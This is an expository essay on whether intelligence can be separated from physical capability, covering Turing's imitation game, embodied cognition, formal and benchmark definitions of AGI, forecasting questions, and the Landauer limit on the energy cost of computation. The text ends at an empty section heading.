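# Thought as a physical process, and intelligence defined apart from physical capability

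## Three claims about thought and physical capability

People commonly treat intelligence and physical capability as separate things. Physical capability is the power to move, sense and change matter, through a body, a robot or other machinery. Intelligence has no agreed definition, but in ordinary speech the word covers reasoning, learning and planning, which a person can do well without being physically strong. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the distinction matter in practice, because a chatbot can write a plan for a bridge but cannot build it. Forecasts of what such systems will do therefore depend on assumptions about what physical resources thinking requires, whether a mind can think well without acting, and how much a good plan achieves if nobody carries it out.

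### Turing's line

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Their answers arrive typed, ideally over a teleprinter (a typewriter that prints what someone types on a distant machine), so that tone of voice doesn't give them away. Turing then asked how often the interrogator would be wrong if a machine took the man's part. In what people now call the Turing test, a judge exchanges text with one human and one machine and has to pick the human.

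Turing thought the game had the advantage of drawing "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". Players communicate by typing, so the interrogator can receive anything they can express in characters but cannot observe their skin, strength or running speed. Players may boast about their strength, but the interrogator may not demand a demonstration. Turing saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise a machine for failing in a beauty competition or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

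Turing's interrogator can still test many abilities. In the sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum, and a move in a chess endgame. These are all cognitive tasks, meaning tasks whose result a person or machine can deliver as information alone, such as text, code, a plan or a decision. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes other efforts to invent "disembodied" tests that do not depend on the constraints of the human body.

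Turing was right to call the line only "fairly" sharp, because the interrogator can still observe one physical quantity, the time each answer takes. His imaginary player takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 (and gets it wrong by 100) and 15 seconds to find checkmate. He conceded that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. The interrogator cannot tell how much energy an answer took.

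Language models, programs that learn to write from very large amounts of text, now do well on tests of intellectual ability. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, analysed 1,023 five-minute games in which a judge compared a person with a machine. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who used slang, and 36% of the time without that role. In 15-minute games with the same role, they picked the newer GPT-5 59% of the time. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, call claims that models pass the test premature, because only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a human when the researchers followed Turing's instructions more closely. But GPT-4 is older than any model that passed in Jones and Bergen's study, so the disagreement may be smaller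 than it looks.

Judges can also ask about bodily experience, but this seems to help them little. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people play in Finnish against ChatGPT 5.2. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. In the 14 rounds where a judge looked for signs of bodily and sensory contact with the world, there were as many right verdicts as wrong ones. That is a small sample, but Jones and Bergen also found questions about the weather and human experiences among the least effective, and they suggest that models can draw on a great deal of writing about such things. By contrast, in an earlier game among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen recount, the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. In either case, a typed conversation can test only what a player says about climbing,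 not the ability to climb.

The game also leaves open how a machine would acquire its abilities. Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. Such a machine might have no legs, so nobody could ask it to go out and fill the coal scuttle, but this did not much concern him. The education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that teaching works wherever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. He reported that many people thought machines should start with a very abstract intellectual activity such as chess, while others might prefer to give a machine the best sense organs that money can buy and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought that people should try both.

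### Three different claims

Someone who objects that intelligence is "really physical" may mean any of these:

1. Thinking is itself a physical process, which takes energy, time and matter.
2. No clean line divides thinking from acting.
3. What a thinker can change in the world depends on its physical means as well as its intelligence.

Writers often conflate these three claims. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), for example, puts physical limitation, metabolic cost (the energy a body uses to keep itself going) and sensorimotor coupling (the loop between sensing and moving) under a single "embodiment constraint", and treats them all as part of what intelligence is. Embodiment means having a body in the physical world through which one senses and acts. A computer in a data centre uses energy without having such a body, so a reader can accept that thought uses energy and still see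 no reason to think that it needs limbs.

### The physical cost of thinking

Few people in this debate deny that thinking takes energy, time and matter. They disagree about how much follows from that. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers argues from "the physical reality of computation" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people over a wide range of tasks, will not arrive. Weighing such arguments requires four units.

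A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Turing measured a machine's storage in bits by taking the base-two logarithm of the number of states it can be in. A wheel with three positions stores log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and the Manchester computer of his day stored about 165,000. He guessed that 10⁹ bits would be enough to play the imitation game well, "at any rate against a blind man", and cited estimates of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits for the brain. His guess now looks low for the method that worked. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models that passed in Jones and Bergen's games, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each.

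A joule is roughly the energy needed to lift a small apple one metre, and a watt is one joule per second. In a forum comment under the name tim_dettmers, Dettmers put the brain's power use at about 20 watts. At that rate, the brain of Turing's player uses about 300 joules during a 15-second pause over a chess move. That is enough energy to raise a one-kilogram bag of flour about 30 metres, although the brain would have used nearly all of it even if the player had not been thinking about the move.

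A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a floating decimal point. It is the usual unit for counting computation, but it does not measure energy. Two chips can carry out the same number of FLOP and use very different amounts of electricity, although physics sets a minimum, called the Landauer limit, for the heat released when a computer erases a bit.

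Thought needs some matter, but the kind of matter is much less restricted. Turing pointed out that any digital computer can imitate any other if it has enough storage and speed. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design that was to store numbers on wheels and cards, would have been a digital computer without electricity, though about 100 times slower than the Manchester machine.

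Thought can be a physical process and still be separate from physical action. A chess computer in a sealed cabinet calculates by an entirely physical process, which draws power, gives off heat and takes time. The computer prints its moves on a slip of paper and never touches the pieces.

### Thinking mixed with acting

The idea that thinking cannot be cleanly separated from acting is found mainly in the study of embodied cognition. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that works through physical interaction, describes embodied cognition as a family of claims rather than a single theory. These accounts emphasise that a creature's perception depends on how it can move, that the build and motion of its body alter the problem of controlling it, and that each action changes what there is to observe next. The survey gives the example of a ledge that one body can step onto and a second has to climb,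 while a third has no safe action. A description of the ledge that omits the body would therefore not tell a creature what it can safely do there.

That example involves legs, but acting doesn't require limbs. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) defines an agent as an entity that continuously senses and interacts with an environment through a loop of perception and action. This includes digital agents, whose outputs are signals that influence their later inputs. For example, a program that repairs software edits a line, runs the code, reads the error message and edits again. Its thinking would usually be worse if it couldn't run anything until it had finished thinking.

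Stronger motors or a robot arm, on the other hand, would not help this program. It mixes thought with action at every step, yet physical equipment beyond the computer itself hardly affects what it can achieve. So "thinking needs a body" does not follow from "thinking involves acting" without a further argument.

### Physical means

An effector is anything through which a decision changes the world, such as a hand, a robot arm, a valve, or a person who carries out a request. Turing remarked that the orders a machine without limbs can obey are bound to be "of a rather intellectual character", and gave doing homework as his example. Because people count as effectors, such a machine may still affect the world a great deal if someone reads what it prints and acts on it. How much it can change depends on who that person is and what equipment they have.

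A prisoner may work out in his cell exactly how to mend a leaking dam. His thinking is complete even though he has handled no concrete, but the dam will leak until someone repairs it. Even a ghost with no material parts that reasoned instantly and without using energy would need a hand, its own or somebody else's, to move a stone. The dependence of results on physical means is therefore separate from the energy that thinking uses, and more efficient computation would not remove it.

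Intelligence and physical means affect each other over time. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* observes that people have developed a wide range of tools for problems that arise from their bodies. A crane is partly the product of earlier thinking, but someone had to build it before it could lift anything.

### Chess, surgery and a laboratory assay

Most real tasks have a mental part and a physical part, listed below. The assay in the last row is a procedure that measures how much of a substance a sample contains or how strongly the substance acts.

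| Task | Mental part | Physical part | When new observations arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a chess move | Compare the legal moves and pick one | Shift the piece | After the opponent's reply |
| Performing surgery | Diagnose, decide whether to operate, plan the approach | Cut, hold, stop bleeding, sew | Continuously, within seconds |
| Running an assay | Choose the question, the doses and the comparison samples; interpret the readings | Measure out liquids, keep them at the right temperature, operate the instrument | During each run and at its end, often hours or days later |

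In chess, choosing a move is separate from carrying it out. A short description gives the whole position, the rules fix what each move does, and nothing that happens while the piece is moving could change the choice. Apart from the extra choice when a pawn promotes, specifying a move takes at most 12 bits, six for the square the piece leaves and six for the square it lands on. Anyone can then carry out the move. No computer of the time could run Turing's chess program, so in 1952 he worked through its instructions himself and played its moves against the computer scientist Alick Glennie. Carrying out a move also takes little energy compared with choosing it. Lifting a 50-gram piece ten centimetres takes about a twentieth of a joule, while a player's brain uses about 300 joules in 15 seconds of thought.

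In surgery, thought is easy to separate from physical action before the operation and hard to separate once it begins. A surgeon can deliver the diagnosis and the decision to operate in writing, and a colleague in another city could supply both. During the operation, the surgeon learns from the resistance of the tissue, and each cut exposes something that no scan showed. *Physical AI* points out that action changes the next observation, and in surgery this happens several times a minute. In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console while instruments on mechanical arms do the cutting, but each action still depends on what the last one revealed, so images have to come back and movements have to go out with very little delay. A written plan could not replace that exchange, because much of what the surgeon decides depends on things nobody knew when the plan was made.

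An assay lies between these cases. A chemist can write the procedure down for a technician or a laboratory robot to follow, and a statistician who has never held a pipette can analyse the readings, so much of the thinking within one run can be separated from the handling. But a technician may notice that a sample has turned cloudy when the protocol did not mention cloudiness, and deciding whether that matters is part of the intellectual work. Thinking and handling are harder to separate over a whole project, because each result affects which assay is worth running next. Better thinking between runs may reduce the number of runs, but a sample that needs 24 hours in the incubator will still take 24 hours.

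## The case for defining intelligence without the body

Supporters of defining intelligence without the body argue that success has several causes and that "intelligence" is most useful as the name of one of them. An examiner can judge a chess player's choice of move, for example, regardless of who moves the piece. Supporters can still accept that thinking uses energy and that a plan changes nothing until somebody carries it out. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, quote the computer scientist John McCarthy, who called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".

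### Reasons for leaving the body out

One reason to define intelligence without the body is to compare agents with very different senses and limbs. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. A test designed around one kind of body puts the others at a disadvantage. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so an experimenter who uses only pictures will underrate them.

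The same problem arises between people. The psychologist David Wechsler thought that early intelligence tests relied too much on words and so disadvantaged deaf people, and he added problems that did not need language. The problem is even clearer with movement. A stroke left the French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby almost completely paralysed, and he then dictated a memoir by blinking his left eyelid. If dexterity were part of intelligence, the stroke would have made him less intelligent by definition, whatever it did to his reasoning. His case shows that someone can think well after losing nearly all power to act, though not that a mind could develop without a body, since he had moved about for 43 years before the stroke.

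The history of intelligence testing also gives some support to defining intelligence without the body. Francis Galton's early tests measured things like reaction time, hearing and physical coordination. In 1905 Alfred Binet turned to more complex mental tasks, such as defining words and counting coins, and his results predicted how well children did at school. But schoolwork is mostly mental, so this is weaker evidence about how people fare in a workshop or on a farm.

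AI adds a practical reason to define intelligence without the body. A developer can copy a program onto a million computers, but somebody has to build each robot arm. If a score mixed the two, an engineer could raise a program's "intelligence" by fitting a better gripper, without changing its code. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) leaves out motor skill and touch for this reason. Its score is meant to measure the mind itself, however good or bad the sensors and motors attached to it.

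### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter, who took the idea furthest, informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their mathematical version, the agent and its environment take turns sending each other symbols. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time, but an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess.

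The agent's universal intelligence is the sum of its results over all such environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
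- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The factor 2 to the power of minus K(μ) gives simpler environments more weight, and every extra bit of description halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. On this scale IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude program that just remembers which actions have brought rewards would score higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective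 on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

A body appears in this scheme only as part of the environment. The symbol "up" might move a cursor or a crane, and the formula is the same either way. Learning to steer a simulated arm adds to the score because the arm is one of the environments in E, but merely owning a strong arm does not. Connecting a program to better machinery changes μ but not π, which is the separation McCarthy had in mind.

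The sum also has no term for the arithmetic steps, memory, energy or running time an agent uses, and K measures only the length of the environment's description. Two machines that always choose the same actions get the same score, even if one runs on a phone and answers in a second while the other needs a power station and takes a century. Legg and Hutter accept that a machine looking up every answer in an absurdly large table would count as intelligent if it performed well enough. AIXI, an ideal agent that takes every environment in E into account, gets the highest possible score, though no computer could run it exactly.

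They considered putting resource limits into the definition and judged them "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real machine faces limits, its results will already reflect them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computation, it would be odd to deny that machines built on it were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. They consider intelligence per unit of computation important, but think it should have a different name.

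The assumption that agent and environment take turns also leaves out the time that thinking takes. The environment waits while the agent thinks, which suits chess without a clock. A surgeon cannot separate thought from action so completely, because the patient keeps bleeding while the surgeon thinks. A programmer could make the simulated patient lose some blood on each turn, but the formula would still not account for how long the agent computes between turns.

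Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a workable test, which they acknowledged was not straightforward. The ranking of agents can also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Legg and Hutter expected this choice to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but had no complete solution.

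### Measures that take people as the standard

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by performance alone, because a developer can get high skill at almost any task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a stated range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's initial knowledge, how much experience it needed, and how far the test differs from what it has encountered before. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

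That idea does not exclude physical tasks. If the tasks included folding shirts, a robot that learned from three demonstrations would do well. But Chollet is mainly interested in abstract reasoning. He sets aside inborn reflexes, such as a baby's grasp, because they are too specific to the human body to matter except to people building an artificial one. The answers to his test puzzles are grids of coloured squares, which a system can deliver as information. His measure counts experience but not energy use, and *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a variant that also counts energy and time.

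Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a less mathematical approach in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They grade a system by how well it performs and how general it is. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They hold that the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but is not required for AGI, whereas the ability to learn new skills is essential. They also allow that a system might need a body to learn some cognitive tasks.

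That compromise is hard to express on their own scale, which has only two grades of generality, narrow and general. A system that can write and plan may already count as general, and its grade would not change if it also learned to repair boilers. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this split and proposed five levels instead.

Hendrycks and colleagues give the most detailed list of what counts as intelligence. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. They take ten domains from it, weight each at 10%, and try to use the kinds of tests psychologists give people.

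| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2% | 4% |
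| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new experiences | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing them | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises a version of the human theory with 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch, the sense of movement and psychomotor skill. It reports that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. A few of their tests still have some connection to the body. One measures reaction time, another requires the system to draw as many circles as it can with a mouse in 20 seconds, and a third is a question about which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase. The zip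 question can be answered without touching a suitcase, but the mouse task depends partly on the controls that the tester provides.

A score based on the same psychological theory can include the body. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on that theory, but gives sensorimotor ability half of its generality score and divides the other half among four kinds of reasoning. Under that rule, a program with perfect reasoning and no sensorimotor ability gets 0.5 out of 1. A paralysed person would also lose marks, even if their thinking were unaffected. Neither weighting follows from the theory alone, so the choice must depend on what the score is for.

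### Tests that include the body

*Other bodies, Other minds* (Harnad, 1991) proposed the best-known rival, the Total Turing Test. Turing's typed game tests only what a machine can do with language, and Harnad compared it to exchanging letters with a pen pal. His version requires a robot that can do everything a person can do, in conversation and in the physical world, so well that nobody can tell the difference. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, he later placed the two tests in a hierarchy that starts with imitations of fragments of human ability and extends beyond robotic behaviour to the internal workings of the body.

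Harnad was responding to the philosopher John Searle, who argued that good replies don't prove that a machine understands. In Searle's example, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book to produce good replies to Chinese messages without understanding them. Harnad thought the robotic test was immune to this argument, because a person who carries out a program's rules for manipulating symbols still isn't doing what the robot's cameras and motors do.

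His aim therefore differed from that of Legg and Hutter, who wanted to rank systems by performance, whether or not those systems understood what they were doing. He also conceded that no Turing test, even the robotic one, can guarantee that a body has a mind. Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, used this concession against him, arguing that if private experience is the only evidence of a mind, adding wheels and arms to the test cannot supply that evidence. The Total Turing Test remains reasonable as a sufficient condition of intelligence, since a robot that passed it would be very capable, but it works badly as a definition because Bauby could not have passed it.

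*Peeking behind the screen* makes the opposite complaint, that the robotic test is unnecessary. It argues that only something with a human life and an almost identical human body could pass Turing's original typed test, if the judges applied it rigorously. That argument was made long before today's chatbots, and Jones and Bergen's results count against it, since judges often mistook programs with no body for the human. Temtsin and colleagues could still reply that those games were not rigorous enough.

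Other physical tests are less demanding. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested asking a machine to go into an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists this test among many competing definitions of AGI. Robotics researchers have begun to use separate names for their goals. *Physical AI* describes "Physical AGI", which would have to work across different tasks, settings and bodies, and *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) gives a five-level scale for robots. Separate names seem better than arguing over the word "AGI", because someone buying accounting software needs to know different things from someone buying a kitchen robot.

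### How the definition moves the forecast

The choice matters a great deal when people forecast "AGI" without saying what they mean. The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions that illustrate this. The weaker one, as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* originally put it, requires a single system that can do four things:

- reliably pass a typed Turing test;
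- score at least 90% on sentences that take common sense to interpret;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

None of these is a physical task. The question about the "first general AI system" does require the system to be able to control a robot that assembles a large model car from instructions. The system must also pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, answer questions well in a wide range of subjects, and solve hard programming problems.

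In a 2026 snapshot, the Metaculus median was 3 September 2027 for the weaker system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. In late 2025, the median had been 17 October 2027 for the weaker system, the subject of *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020), and June 2033 for the general one. The median for the general system therefore moved about two and a half years earlier, while the median for the weaker one moved only six weeks. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about robots, but the medians cannot show this, because the general system also has to pass the harder mental tests.

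In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about work of all kinds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For fully automating every occupation, the forecast reached 50% only in 2116.

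| What has to happen | Physical work included? | Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI passes four tests | No | 2026 | September 2027 |
| First general AI system passes mental tests and assembles a model car | One task | 2026 | November 2030 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Yes | Late 2023 | 2047 |
| Machines can fully automate every occupation | Yes | Late 2023 | 2116 |

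A definition that leaves out physical work does not necessarily give an earlier date. Suppose a forecaster defined AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This would not require a robot, but it is a much higher standard than passing a few tests and assembling one kit, so the date could well be later than November 2030. The answers to the two AI Impacts questions differ by 69 years, even though both questions cover physical work and an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so wording alone can apparently affect a forecast more than whether physical work is included.

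None of these comparisons therefore isolates the effect of the body. To isolate it, a researcher would have to ask similar groups of forecasters two questions with the same performance standard and the same rules for deciding the answer, differing only in whether physical tasks count.

### From a score to its consequences

A definition of intelligence can be sound for measurement and still mislead people about consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine's horsepower. An engineer can test an engine fairly on a bench, without a car around it, and learn a lot about the engine, but the test won't show whether anyone has built the wheels.

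They warn that their score does not directly predict automation, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. They add that strategically important systems may arrive before AGI, such as a program that is very good at attacking computer networks but poor at music and long-term memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that definitions of this kind do not specify whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted, so the score does not show whether the system could run a project without someone telling it what to do next.

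The Legg-Hutter score has a similar limitation because it gives less weight to environments that take longer to describe. A full description of one building site would presumably take far more than 1,000 bits, so performance there could add at most 2^-1,000 to the total. A machine could fail completely on that site with no detectable effect on its score.

To conclude that a system will transform the economy because it matches people at cognitive tasks, a forecaster also needs premises about how much valuable work is cognitive and how easily the system can get people or machines to do the rest. Dettmers's complaint that definitions of AGI omit physical tasks and resources is fair if someone uses the definition to skip those premises. But including physical tasks in the definition can lead to the opposite mistake. A forecaster who insists on the coffee test may be right to expect AGI to come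 late but wrongly conclude that little will change before then, even though a system that fails the test may already be able to do a company's accounts.

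## The case for measuring intelligence against the energy it uses

Legg and Hutter's formula leaves out the energy a machine uses. Some researchers think a physical account of intelligence should include it. Their case is partly practical, since electricity costs money and batteries run down. It also rests on physics, because a computer that erases information has to give off a minimum amount of heat, however well engineers build it.

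### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always produces heat. His argument depends on entropy, which measures how many arrangements a physical system could be in, given what an observer knows about it. If there are W equally likely arrangements, the entropy is k ln W. Here ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. (Kelvins measure temperature from absolute zero, and room temperature is about 300 of them.)

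Take a memory that holds one bit and is equally likely to contain 0 or 1. Erasing it means resetting it to 0 by a procedure that works in the same way whatever the memory contained. The minimum heat follows in four steps:

1. Before the reset the memory could be in either of two states, so its entropy is k ln 2.
2. After the reset it can be in only one state, so its entropy is k ln 1, which is zero. The memory has lost k ln 2 of entropy.
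3. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall on average. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb an amount of heat Q. So Q/T must be at least k ln 2, which gives

$$Q \geq kT \ln 2$$

At 300 kelvins, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most roughly 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. The argument doesn't depend on the details of transistors or neurons, so it applies to any kind of memory.

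Ordinary computers erase bits constantly, even when nobody deletes a file. An AND gate, one of the basic parts of a chip, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so once the gate discards the inputs, nobody can work out what they were. Physicists call an operation logically irreversible if its output does not determine its input.

The limit also bears on an old puzzle about whether intelligence could get around the second law of thermodynamics. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a "demon" that watches the molecules of a gas and opens and closes a trapdoor so that the fast molecules collect on one side and the slow ones on the other. The resulting temperature difference could drive an engine, even though the sorting seems to take no energy. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) recounts how Charles Bennett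 and, independently, Oliver Penrose noticed that the demon has to remember what it has observed. Its memory is finite, so it must eventually erase something, and the energy needed to erase it cancels the gain from sorting.

Michael Frank, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, thinks people often misread Landauer's principle. A computer can in theory push a purely random bit, unrelated to anything else, out into the surroundings as heat without raising total entropy, because the bit was already entropy. Frank argues in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) that the permanent loss happens when a computer discards a bit correlated with its other data, such as the result of a sum whose inputs it still holds. The surroundings scramble the bit, and nobody can recover the correlation. Most bits in a working computer are results of this kind, so the limit still applies to ordinary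 computing.

### Testing the limit with a bead in water

The heat from one erasure is so small that nobody measured it for half a century. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012) reported the first direct test in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*. Three of them gave a fuller account in *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015).

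Their one-bit memory was a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, floating in water. A laser beam attracted the bead, and they switched the beam rapidly between two points to create two traps with a barrier between them. The bead stood for 0 in the left trap and 1 in the right. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser to lower the barrier, moved the water to push the bead left, and raised the barrier again. The bead ended up in the left trap in nearly every run, wherever it had started.

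They calculated the heat from the force on the bead and the path it took, and repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times. Slower erasures gave off less heat. Their fitted curve gives about 1.5 kT for a 10-second push and just under 1 kT for a 30-second push. When they estimated from the data where the curve would level off for an extremely slow push, they got 0.72 kT, close to the theoretical limit of 0.69 kT. The limit applies only to the average, and in some single runs the bead gave off less heat because random collisions with water molecules happened to carry it the right way.

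Erasures that sometimes fail are also cheaper. If a procedure succeeds with probability p, the minimum falls to

$$kT\,[\ln 2 + p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)]$$

At a success rate of 80%, the limit for partial erasure is only 0.19 kT. One of the slow, gentle versions worked about 80% of the time and gave off 0.26 kT on average, which is above that limit but below the one for full erasure. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* describes the 2012 experiment as a test under partial erasure. The paper's own test replaced the laser traps with virtual ones, which a feedback system created by tracking a particle and pushing it.

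*Information-thermodynamics link revisited* (2019) objects that such experiments count only the heat from the particle and leave out the work of controlling the traps. The dimmed laser beam carried 15 milliwatts, so during a 30-second push it delivered about 0.45 joules, more than 10²⁰ times the Landauer limit. This extra energy cannot show that the limit is too high, but it suggests that no complete device has come near the limit, and perhaps that the true minimum for a complete device is larger. Frank found the results unsurprising because he thought the principle followed from physics that was already a century old.

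### Computing without erasing

The limit applies to erasing information, so a computer could avoid it by never erasing anything. Frank credits Bennett with rigorously proving that this is possible, which Landauer had not fully understood at first. The computer saves every intermediate result as it calculates, so that each step can be undone. It then copies the answer into blank memory and runs the calculation backwards, which turns the intermediate results back into blank space and leaves only the original input and the answer.

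The answer still takes up memory that used to be blank. If the computer needs that memory for something else and can no longer undo the calculation, it has to erase the answer, which releases heat. A reversible computer can therefore do a very long calculation with very little heat, but a system with limited memory that takes in new observations every day will eventually have to overwrite old ones.

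Reversible computing is also slow. In the bead experiment, halving the heat above the limit meant making the push take twice as long. Reversible steps have a similar trade-off, and produce no heat only if they take forever. Today's chips aren't reversible, but Frank thinks that reversible machines could keep becoming more efficient with no known end.

### The energy budget of a brain

The Landauer limit sets a ceiling on how many bits a brain could erase with its energy. At a body temperature of 310 kelvins, erasing one bit takes at least 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain running on 20 watts could therefore erase at most about 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

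Comparing this with a computer requires an estimate of how much arithmetic the computer would have to do to match a brain. The most thorough estimate is in Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough, given the right software. Most of his methods gave answers between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, and he put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%.

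Nvidia's B200, a recent AI chip, can do up to about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers and draws up to 1,000 watts, so it uses about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP.

| Brain's work, in FLOP per second | Brain's energy per FLOP | Minimal erasures the brain could afford per FLOP | Power a B200 would need for the same FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹² joules | 670 million | 4.4 watts |
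| 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules | 6.7 million | 440 watts |
| 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules | 67,000 | 44,000 watts |

On the middle estimate, the brain is about 22 times as efficient as the chip. On the highest it is more than 2,000 times as efficient, but on the lowest the chip is more efficient. The common claim that brains are vastly more efficient than computers is therefore less certain than it sounds, because estimates of how much computation the brain does are far more uncertain than estimates of its energy use.

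The chip's figures also overstate its efficiency in practice, because they assume that it does arithmetic at full speed without waiting for data, and they leave out cooling and the rest of the computer. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026), which proposes two of the measures described below, assumes in a worked example that training uses 4 × 10⁻¹² joules per FLOP, nine times the B200's best figure. Memory is also a limit. In *Brain Efficiency*, the AI writer Jacob Cannell calculated that a single graphics chip of 2021 could do enough arithmetic for a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed.

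### Why a FLOP is not an erasure

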